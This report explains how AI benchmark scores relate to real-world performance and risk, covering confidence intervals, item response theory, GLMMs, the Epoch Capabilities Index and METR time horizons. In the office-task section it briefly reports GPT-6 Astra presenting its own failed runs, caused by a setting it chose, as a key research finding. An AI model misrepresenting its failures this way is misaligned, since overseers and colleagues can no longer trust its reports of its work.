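# Measuring what AI systems can do and how their errors become risk: statistical error, performance measures and the communication of uncertainty

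## What a claim about an AI system's performance says and leaves out

Developers usually use a number to describe how well an AI system works. The number usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case, each answer is either right or wrong, and the score is the share that are right. Benchmarks cover school arithmetic, social bias, medical advice, software repair and many other subjects. Many people outside engineering also read the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments on a draft guide to such tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also addresses business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the technical staff who fit AI into other products.

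A score describes how a system did on a past test. Most people who read one want to know how often the system will be wrong in their own work, and what will happen when it is. Estimating that from a score takes some statistics and a good deal of knowledge about where the system will be used.

### One sentence from a brochure

Suppose an AI system reads family doctors' hospital referral letters and flags the urgent ones. If a buyer reads that the system is "92% accurate on 400 test cases", this means that somebody ran it on 400 letters and it sorted 368 correctly and 32 wrongly.

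The software company that sells the system is its provider, the hospital that uses it is the deployer, and the nurse who books appointments according to its flags is the user. The EU's AI Act uses the first two terms in nearly this sense. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One person can fill two of these roles, as when a doctor who practises alone buys a tool and relies on it.

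Before buying the system, the hospital needs to know what the test measured and which of the system's errors matter for risk in this hospital and with its patients. It also needs to know what the company should tell it, and what it should tell its nurses, about how far to rely on the figure.

### Which cases and which errors

If the 400 letters came from the archive of one teaching hospital, typed and with full patient histories, then the 92% figure describes performance on letters like those. It is little evidence of how well the system would work at a hospital whose doctors send two-line notes.

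Workado, a US company, advertised a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, alleged in a complaint that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, about what a coin toss would achieve. Workado had told customers that the tool was developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the complaint alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing. The company settled, and the FTC's final order forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC's announcement doesn't give the number of texts tested or the mix of human and AI writing among them, but a 45-point difference is hard to attribute to chance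 unless the test was very small.

NIST gives a similar warning about its own work. It has begun to test AI models on data that it keeps secret so that no developer can train on it. The programme's *FAQs* caution readers against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. The programme has only a few datasets so far, and NIST thinks that some generalisation may become possible once it has many.

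Even when a system is tested on the right letters, its accuracy figure counts all errors equally. Suppose 32 of the 400 test letters were urgent. A system that never flagged anything would sort the other 368 correctly and score 92%. A system that caught all 32 urgent letters but raised 32 false alarms would also score 92%. The hospital might well pay for the second system, but the first is worthless to it.

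### How certain the figure is

Even a hospital with exactly the right kind of letters should not expect to see exactly 92%. The figure is an estimate, calculated from a limited test, of the share that the system would sort correctly over all letters of that kind. Nobody observes that true value. NIST's *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for AI testing calls it generalized accuracy, and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test. An estimate can miss the true value in two different ways.

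Sampling error comes from testing only some cases, or each case only a few times. Another 400 letters from the same pile might have given 90% or 94%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, using several prompt wordings and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, these differences were not statistically significant, so they don't establish a ranking of the prompts. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the setup the same.

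Systematic error pushes the estimate in the same direction however many cases the tester adds. If whoever labelled the test letters habitually marked a certain kind of urgent letter as routine, using 4,000 letters would only give the wrong figure more precisely. Even prominent tests sometimes have faulty answer keys. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, at 43% across its first three tiers, and rescales old scores to allow for it. By that estimate, a system that solved every problem in those tiers would have scored about 57%, however many times the test was run.

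Running more cases and more repetitions reduces sampling error, but systematic error remains until someone finds and fixes the fault that causes it. It may be impossible to tell from the score alone that there is a fault.

### Under what settings

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use "operational context" for the conditions under which a model is run: how the tester accesses it, its configuration, any extra tools, the limits on how much text it may process, and the hardware. Each of these can change a score, and the brochure's sentence gives none of them.

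An AI system's score can depend on how testers reach it. Testers mostly use a model's API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another, while most people type into a chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, using nine benchmarks and running every question five times. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and all seven systems did worse in the chat window. The ranking of the systems could also change. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the chat window.

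Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the companies serve the same version of a model through both channels, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models. This matters a lot for explaining the gap but less to a buyer, because in either case the score is for something other than the product the buyer would use.

Other settings have effects of similar size. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks to ChatGPT and to the matching API. Switching on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same programming tasks on machines with different memory and processor limits, and it scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. Many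 product comparisons rely on leads of less than 3 points, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leads that small on such tests until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

It is therefore good practice to write down a test's settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the EU to work on common testing methods. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks testers to record the model version, the service that ran it, the wording of the prompts, the scoring configuration and whether the model's safeguards were on.

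### What a system can do and what it usually does

Two careful testers can give the same system very different scores because they want to measure different things. A tester who wants to know what the system can do at its best can legitimately adjust the prompt until it suits the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a poorly suited prompt gives little information about what the model could do with a good one. Epoch AI goes further when it combines many benchmarks into one index. It uses each model's highest score across the recorded settings, with the stated aim of capturing the upper end of the model's capabilities.

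The nurse gets one answer per letter, under whatever settings the hospital has, and she is concerned with how the system usually behaves, not with the upper end of its performance. When Encarnación and colleagues asked each question three times under unchanged conditions, the chosen answer varied for up to 21% of the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, groups its tasks into families of four related prompts and scores whether a system stays correct across the variants and over repeated tries.

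A provider could truthfully report very different numbers for the same system. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of sorting a certain letter correctly on each try, independent of the other tries. Over four tries, it has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once, but only about a 66% chance of being right all four times.

### Why a score is not a risk

The hospital will have to answer for the consequences of the system's failures, which are a separate matter from its accuracy. The AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an accuracy score measures neither.

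The probability that an error causes harm depends on how people act on the flags. If the nurse reads every letter herself, she may catch most of the mistakes, but if she reads only the flagged ones, a missed letter can lie in the queue for weeks. The number of errors depends on volume. If the 8% error rate carried over unchanged, a clinic with 50 letters a month would see about 4 errors, and a hospital group with 5,000 would see about 400. Errors also differ in severity. The scoring rule counts a false alarm and a miss as one wrong answer each, although a false alarm takes an early appointment from somebody else and a patient whose letter is missed may lose the chance of treatment in time.

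AI systems that do well on tests of medical knowledge can still give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 large language models (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots) and 4 specialised clinical tools on 1,100 tasks drawn from consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Experts had judged 4,249 possible steps in managing the patients. Applied directly, the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which may partly explain why the systems do better on tests, since an exam made up of set questions gives them few chances to leave something out.

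The 24.6% figure is much closer to what a hospital needs than an exam score because it accounts for severity, but it is still not a measure of risk. It is the highest figure among the systems, and it assumes that someone follows the advice unchanged. In many clinics, a doctor would review the advice first, and a benchmark of the AI alone cannot measure how often that doctor would notice a missing test.

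A risk estimate therefore needs information from both the provider and the deployer. The provider knows the test results, and the deployer knows, or can find out, how many letters arrive, how many are urgent and who checks the flags. The AI Act already defines performance partly in terms of use, as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified. NIST's draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) similarly offers organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives.

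A hospital that cannot run its own trial relies heavily on what the provider reports alongside a performance figure. NIST warns that unstated assumptions, muddled notions of performance and poorly quantified uncertainty can make benchmark results difficult or impossible to use for decisions. NIST's own *AITE Test Results* page is a good example of fuller reporting. One entry, for a system that reads measurements of quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), gives the version of the test set, the submission date and an average squared error of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30. A reader can see which test produced the figure and roughly how far chance could have moved it. The entry does not cover the consequences of a misread image for a particular laboratory, which only that laboratory can work out.

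## Capability as a quantity inferred from test scores

The hospital in the referral example wants its system to catch the urgent letters and leave the others alone. It is harder to say what a chatbot must do to be good at "reasoning" or "general understanding", yet developers publish scores for these too. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a score measures a capability only if the tester says what the capability is and how it produces right and wrong answers. They call this account a theory of capability.

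People who design exams for humans have long worried about construct validity, which is how far a test measures the property it is named after. Jo and Wilson illustrate the problem with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark meant to test understanding and reasoning. A single question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. If a new model scores five points higher, nobody can tell from the total which of these improved.

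### The theory behind an average

Most testers mark each answer and take the average. That already commits them to a theory, even if they never state one. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a test result as a true score plus a random error:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages out to zero and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability. This is a fair approximation for people, who misread one question and guess another correctly. Jo and Wilson think it is a bad one for AI systems, whose mistakes vary systematically with a question's wording and formatting, the sampling settings and the earlier conversation. Averaging doesn't remove such errors.

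A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same few people wrote all of them. If their style happens to suit a model and raises its score by four points, testers cannot distinguish that gain from ability using the results alone. They can reword each question many times, which helps to the extent that the rewordings resemble how real users would ask, but nobody knows exactly how they would.

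The choice of theory can matter even after the rewording. Jo and Wilson gave eight language and reasoning tasks, in several wordings, to seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and analysed the same answers under four theories. Two of the theories treat capability as a set of skills and assume that a model solves a question only when it has every skill the question needs. Under one of them, only a lower estimate of social reasoning could explain a model's failures at recommending films. The other included world knowledge as an extra skill that the film questions also drew on, so the analysis could attribute part of the failure to a lack of world knowledge. Estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher under this theory.

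So a verdict like "weak at social reasoning" depends partly on the analyst's diagram of skills. Rankings were less fragile, since the plain average and a more elaborate measure of ability mostly put the seven models in the same order. Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is right, but they ask testers to publish a short card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the tester averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under a different theory.

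### Whether prediction is enough

A score can be useful for prediction even without a theory of what it measures. A bank, for example, can use a credit score that forecasts defaults without having a theory of thrift. Jo and Wilson consider the objection that useful prediction is all a buyer needs, and they concede much of it because they agree that results in actual use are the final test. But people also use benchmark scores to support claims about general progress or safety, far from the setting in which anyone checked them. A buyer who doesn't know what a score measures has little basis for deciding whether the old predictions still apply.

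Plain averages are also not very good at predicting performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) discusses a model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark. Someone who knows only that average has to give the model the same 79.8% chance on a very easy problem as on a very difficult one. The average is also a poor guide to the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks. A better forecast requires a property of the system and a property of the question that together predict whether the system will answer correctly, which already amounts to a modest theory of capability.

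The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about what happens outside the range where somebody has checked the predictions. A hospital that has tried a system on its own letters for a year can rely on that record and ignore theory. If it has to choose a system from published scores instead, it is extrapolating, and must assume something about why those scores would apply to its own letters.

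### Two accuracies with different intervals

A tester should at least name the estimand, the exact quantity that the test is meant to estimate. NIST distinguishes two such quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the announcement, defines both formally.

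A system has some chance of answering a given question correctly on one try. Benchmark accuracy is the average of that chance over the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population of similar questions, of which the benchmark's questions are a sample. The share of correct answers in the test estimates both, but the size of the error can differ between them.

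In an invented benchmark of 200 questions, a system always gets 120 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the last 40 right half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 70%. An estimate of benchmark accuracy from a single run can vary only because of the last 40 questions, since the results on the other 160 never change. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were chosen. Another 200 from the same population might have included 130 that the system always gets right, or 110. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.

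| Quantity | One try per question | Ten tries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 70% ± 3.1 points | 70% ± 1.0 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 70% ± 6.4 points | 70% ± 5.6 points |

Repeating the test can bring the first interval arbitrarily close to zero, but in this example the second cannot fall below about 5.5 points unless the tester adds new questions.

Analysts often estimate the standard error with a textbook shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A tester who uses the shortcut without saying which accuracy they are measuring may therefore be overstating the uncertainty.

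Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose systems A and B each answer the 200 questions the same way every time. A solves 30 that B fails, B solves 20 that A fails, and they agree on the other 150. A scores 5 points higher on this benchmark, however many times the test is repeated. The evidence that A would also lead over the wider population of questions is the 30–20 split among the 50 where they disagree. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The 95% interval for A's lead in generalized accuracy runs from roughly −2 to +12 points, so the test hasn't established that A would do better on new questions. NIST notes that pairs of real models can show this pattern on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

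Most buyers want generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity when the test contains everything the system will ever face, as when a firm checks a form-reading tool on all 60 of its standard forms. The wider interval accounts for chance in the selection of questions only if the questions resemble a random sample from the population the buyer cares about. The archive of one teaching hospital, for example, is not a random sample of the nation's referral letters.

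### Ability minus difficulty

Neither kind of accuracy uses the fact that some questions are harder than others. Item response theory, which came out of exam design and now underlies adaptive tests for students, does. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

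The chance that a system answers a question correctly is a logistic function of its ability minus the question's difficulty, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A system with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the question. Many versions of the model add a slope for each question, so that some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others.

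Statisticians call ability and difficulty latent because nobody observes them directly. A computer program estimates both by finding the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most plausible. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on one, because that task had harder questions.

Keller and colleagues build on the same idea with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. Other sciences have long used GLMMs, but AI testers rarely do. "Generalized" refers to the curve that turns a sum of effects into a probability. "Mixed" means that the analyst treats some quantities as fixed unknowns, usually including each system's ability, and others as random draws from a population. Here the question difficulties are the random draws, and the analyst typically assumes that they follow a bell curve and estimates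 its width from the data.

That assumption connects ability to generalized accuracy. Once the program has estimated the spread of difficulties in the population, it can average the chance of success over all questions in the population, including those nobody has written yet. For example, if difficulties are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, a system with ability 1 has a 73% chance of success on the typical question, but its generalized accuracy is only about 65%.

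The model's assumptions allow narrower intervals. Fitting all the systems together uses every system's answers to estimate how hard each question is, so the analyst learns more from the same test. But the accuracy of the intervals depends on how well the model matches reality. Question difficulties might form two clusters rather than the bell curve the model assumes. A question may also be hard for one family of systems and easy for another, which a model with a single difficulty per question cannot represent. NIST says that GLMMs need more assumptions than plain averaging but offer some ways to check them.

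### What NIST found on 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the GLMM on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models, which they ran through APIs on GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. In a simulation, the researchers set the true accuracy themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers it. When the GLMM was well specified, it recovered generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty than averaging.

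On the real GPQA-Diamond results, the methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy and differed mainly in the width of their intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple textbook method gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated tries gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. A reader who uses the simple method will therefore mostly get the same central figure with a more cautious range. The true accuracy is unknown for real data, so the narrower intervals are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold.

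Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had particularly high difficulty estimates for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a buyer shouldn't assume that a system that can answer expert questions can also answer those labelled easier. The estimates can also help testers find questions that may be faulty.

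The GLMM also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated tries at the same question, which an average combines. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, a model tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. On the logic problems, it was more likely to succeed on one try and fail on the next. A tester would therefore learn more from rerunning the logic test than the table test.

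### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, treating each one as if it were a single exam question with its own difficulty and slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which is intended partly to track progress over the years and detect sudden accelerations. A single benchmark is unsuitable for this because it can't measure further gains once the best models score close to 100%.

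Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks used to calculate its capability index, though no model needs to have been tested on all of them. When some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Chains of these overlaps put every model and benchmark on one scale. A model can be included in the index once it has at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low.

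To calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark, Epoch AI's *Methodology* subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the model's capability, multiplies the difference by the benchmark's slope, and applies the logistic function. The numbers on the capability scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. How much one point changes the expected score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have very different slopes.

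| Model's place on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Near the middle of each benchmark's score range, one ECI point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. At higher scores, it adds less on both and almost nothing on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best. By the formula, those five points would raise a WeirdML score from about 87% to 91%, but an ARC-AGI score only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

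Epoch AI publishes each model's position with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true position if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its distance from them. An error in the spacing of the anchors therefore causes larger errors for models farther from them. If the data had misplaced the anchors by the equivalent of one point, a model at 174 would be off by about two points.

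Index values also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the whole index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list them at 169 and 166. Differences of two or three points at the top of the index are about as large as these revisions.

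### Ability in hours of human work

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The curve is again logistic, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, so the figure does not mean that the model can be trusted with such tasks, or that it works for four hours itself.

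A model's success rate on shorter tasks depends on how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, a model that succeeds on half of four-hour tasks will succeed on two-thirds of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore four hours at 50% reliability, but only one hour for an employer who needs 80%. On such a curve, a small error in the success rate also produces a large error in the horizon. If this model's true success rate on four-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be six hours.

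When the index began, a gain of 5 ECI points seemed to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the earlier relationship still held, the time horizon would be doubling roughly every four months, and the step from 169 to 174 would be one doubling. But Epoch AI observed that relationship among weaker models and offered it only as an example of how a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another, so it is a poor basis for claims about the models of late 2026.

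The horizon is more firmly linked to the outside world than an index point is, since anybody can time a person doing a job. Its construct validity is still open to question, because human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. NIST found only a weak match between human labels and model difficulty, which is a reason for some caution.

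### The index against a day's work at Epoch

In the autumn of 2026 Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own office, which is a fair test of whether the index predicts performance outside benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt per task without human help.

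*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results as the share of items met on the checklist that a human employee's work would have to satisfy. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although they were three points apart on the index. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models, which had since taken the top of the index, along with four others. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

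Under the index's formula, two models with equal capability have equal expected scores on any benchmark that fits the scale. Part of a 17-point gap could be luck. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in October, would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a 17-point gap would not be conclusive.

Still, there are good reasons to expect gaps like this. A single score doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled an office that needed a model more for software than for mathematics. The index also uses each model's best recorded benchmark scores, whereas the work tasks in October allowed only one attempt.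 And benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A model has little opportunity to make that kind of mistake on a benchmark of questions with set answers.

The index is more useful when the gap between models is wide. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined office tasks, and the best of them also trail by six or seven months on a cybersecurity version of the index. It seems reasonable to use the ECI to rule out models 20 points behind. A buyer choosing between two models three points apart would learn more by giving both some of the actual work.

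Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% on the office tasks does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. The model may have met the easier items on the checklist, and staff would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a colleague had handed them in. The average would also understate how much of the office's whole workload the models can handle, because it covers work that they cannot yet do to standard. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the office now partly automates that step.

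## Sampling error and confidence intervals

Epoch AI's 11 office tasks were too few to show whether a 17-point difference between two models was due to chance. How much chance can change a score depends on the number of questions, how they were chosen, and how many times the system tried each one. Current practice largely goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark as an experiment and applies formulas that other sciences have long used. Miller assumes that the questions are a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar ones, and so aims to estimate generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across that population.

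Many developers still publish scores without confidence intervals or other measures of sampling error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a system's true accuracy over the whole population is p, and a tester marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average mark is then p. A single mark lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

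p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of n marks has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed share instead. For a system that gets 85 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

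A single mark can only be 0 or 1, but by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent marks varies from test to test in roughly a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% confidence interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 85 out of 100, it runs from 78.0% to 92.0%.

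The 95% describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true accuracy if the test were repeated many times. It doesn't follow that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between 78.0% and 92.0%. That claim requires a credible interval, which also depends on an assumption about how plausible each accuracy was before the test.

### Perfect scores and the Wilson interval

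If a system gets 20 of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The normal interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though a system with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about one time in eight. If the system gets 19 of 20 right, the interval extends to about 105%, which is above the maximum possible accuracy.

Both faults come from calculating the standard error at the observed share. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed going through the possible true accuracies instead, and keeping each one that would put the observed score within 1.96 of its own standard errors. If the true accuracy were 76.7%, the standard error on 100 questions would be 4.2 points, and a score of 85% would be just close enough. At a true accuracy of 90.7% the standard error would be 2.9 points, and 85% would again be at the limit. The Wilson interval for 85 of 100 is therefore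 76.7% to 90.7%. With s for the observed share and z for 1.96, the general formula is

( s + z²/2n ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the middle of the Wilson interval is the score the system would have had with about four extra questions, half of them right and half wrong. These extra questions change the score a lot on a test of 20 questions but hardly at all on a test of 2,000. For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the same formula for AI agents that operate a computer, even with only three runs of a task. Three successes in three runs give an interval from 44% to 100%.

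For the referral system that sorted 368 of 400 letters correctly, the Wilson interval is 88.9% to 94.3%. A hospital that requires at least 90% can't be confident that the system meets its standard.

The relevant sample size is the number of cases used to calculate a figure, which can be much smaller than the number in the whole test. Only 32 of the 400 letters were urgent. If the system caught 29 of them, its catch rate would be 91%, with a confidence interval from about 76% to 97%. Anglin calculates that estimating a rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 relevant cases, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 560. If 8% of letters are urgent, finding 145 urgent ones requires collecting about 1,800 letters.

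### What repeating each question can reduce

Miller separates the luck of the individual tries from the luck in the choice of questions. Each question has its own chance of a right answer. The between-question variance is the variance of those chances across the population, and the within-question variance is the average variance of a single try around its question's own chance. If the tester asks each question K times and averages the marks,

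variance of the score = ( between-question variance + within-question variance / K ) / n

More questions reduce both parts, but more tries reduce only the second.

In Miller's example, the chances of success on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds, so the confidence interval can narrow by at most 42%.

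On real benchmarks the gain from repeated runs can be much smaller. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, where the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. With a fixed budget, it was best there to add questions until they ran out and then vary the prompts.

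New questions can cost far more than new runs, however. Zhou and Wen give a formula for the most economical number of runs per problem:

runs = √( (within-question variance × cost of a new problem) / (between-question variance × cost of a run) )

For their median model, the within-question variance was about a third of the between-question variance. If writing and checking a new question costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per question is about six, and if it costs ten times as much, about two. They found that precision changes little when the number of runs is close to the best one. They think the main reason to repeat questions is to measure the two variances, for which two or three runs are enough.

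A tester who runs 99 problems five times and treats the results as 495 separate questions will get a confidence interval that is too narrow for performance on new problems. On Zhou and Wen's data, such intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99 problems alone.

Some testers try to remove random variation between tries by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In the evenly spread example, the within-question variance disappears but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single ordinary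 try, and repetition can no longer reduce it. The expected score may also change. If the chances were spread evenly between one-third and 1, it would rise from 67% to 75% without any improvement in the model. When a model answers without reasoning first, a sounder method is to use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the mark.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of questions from the same group:

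clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (first mark − average score) × (second mark − average score)

The sum includes every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the variance rises. If the marks within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

When Miller applied this to Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same arithmetic problems in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading benchmark like DROP. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension were probably too narrow.

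Survey statisticians have a simpler formula for the same problem, which they developed for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. They call the increase in variance the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in the marks that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, grouping doesn't change the standard error, but if ρ is 1, every question in a group gives the same result, so the group provides only as much information as one question. The effective number of questions is n divided by the design effect. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so Miller's threefold widening corresponds to a design effect of about 9. DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

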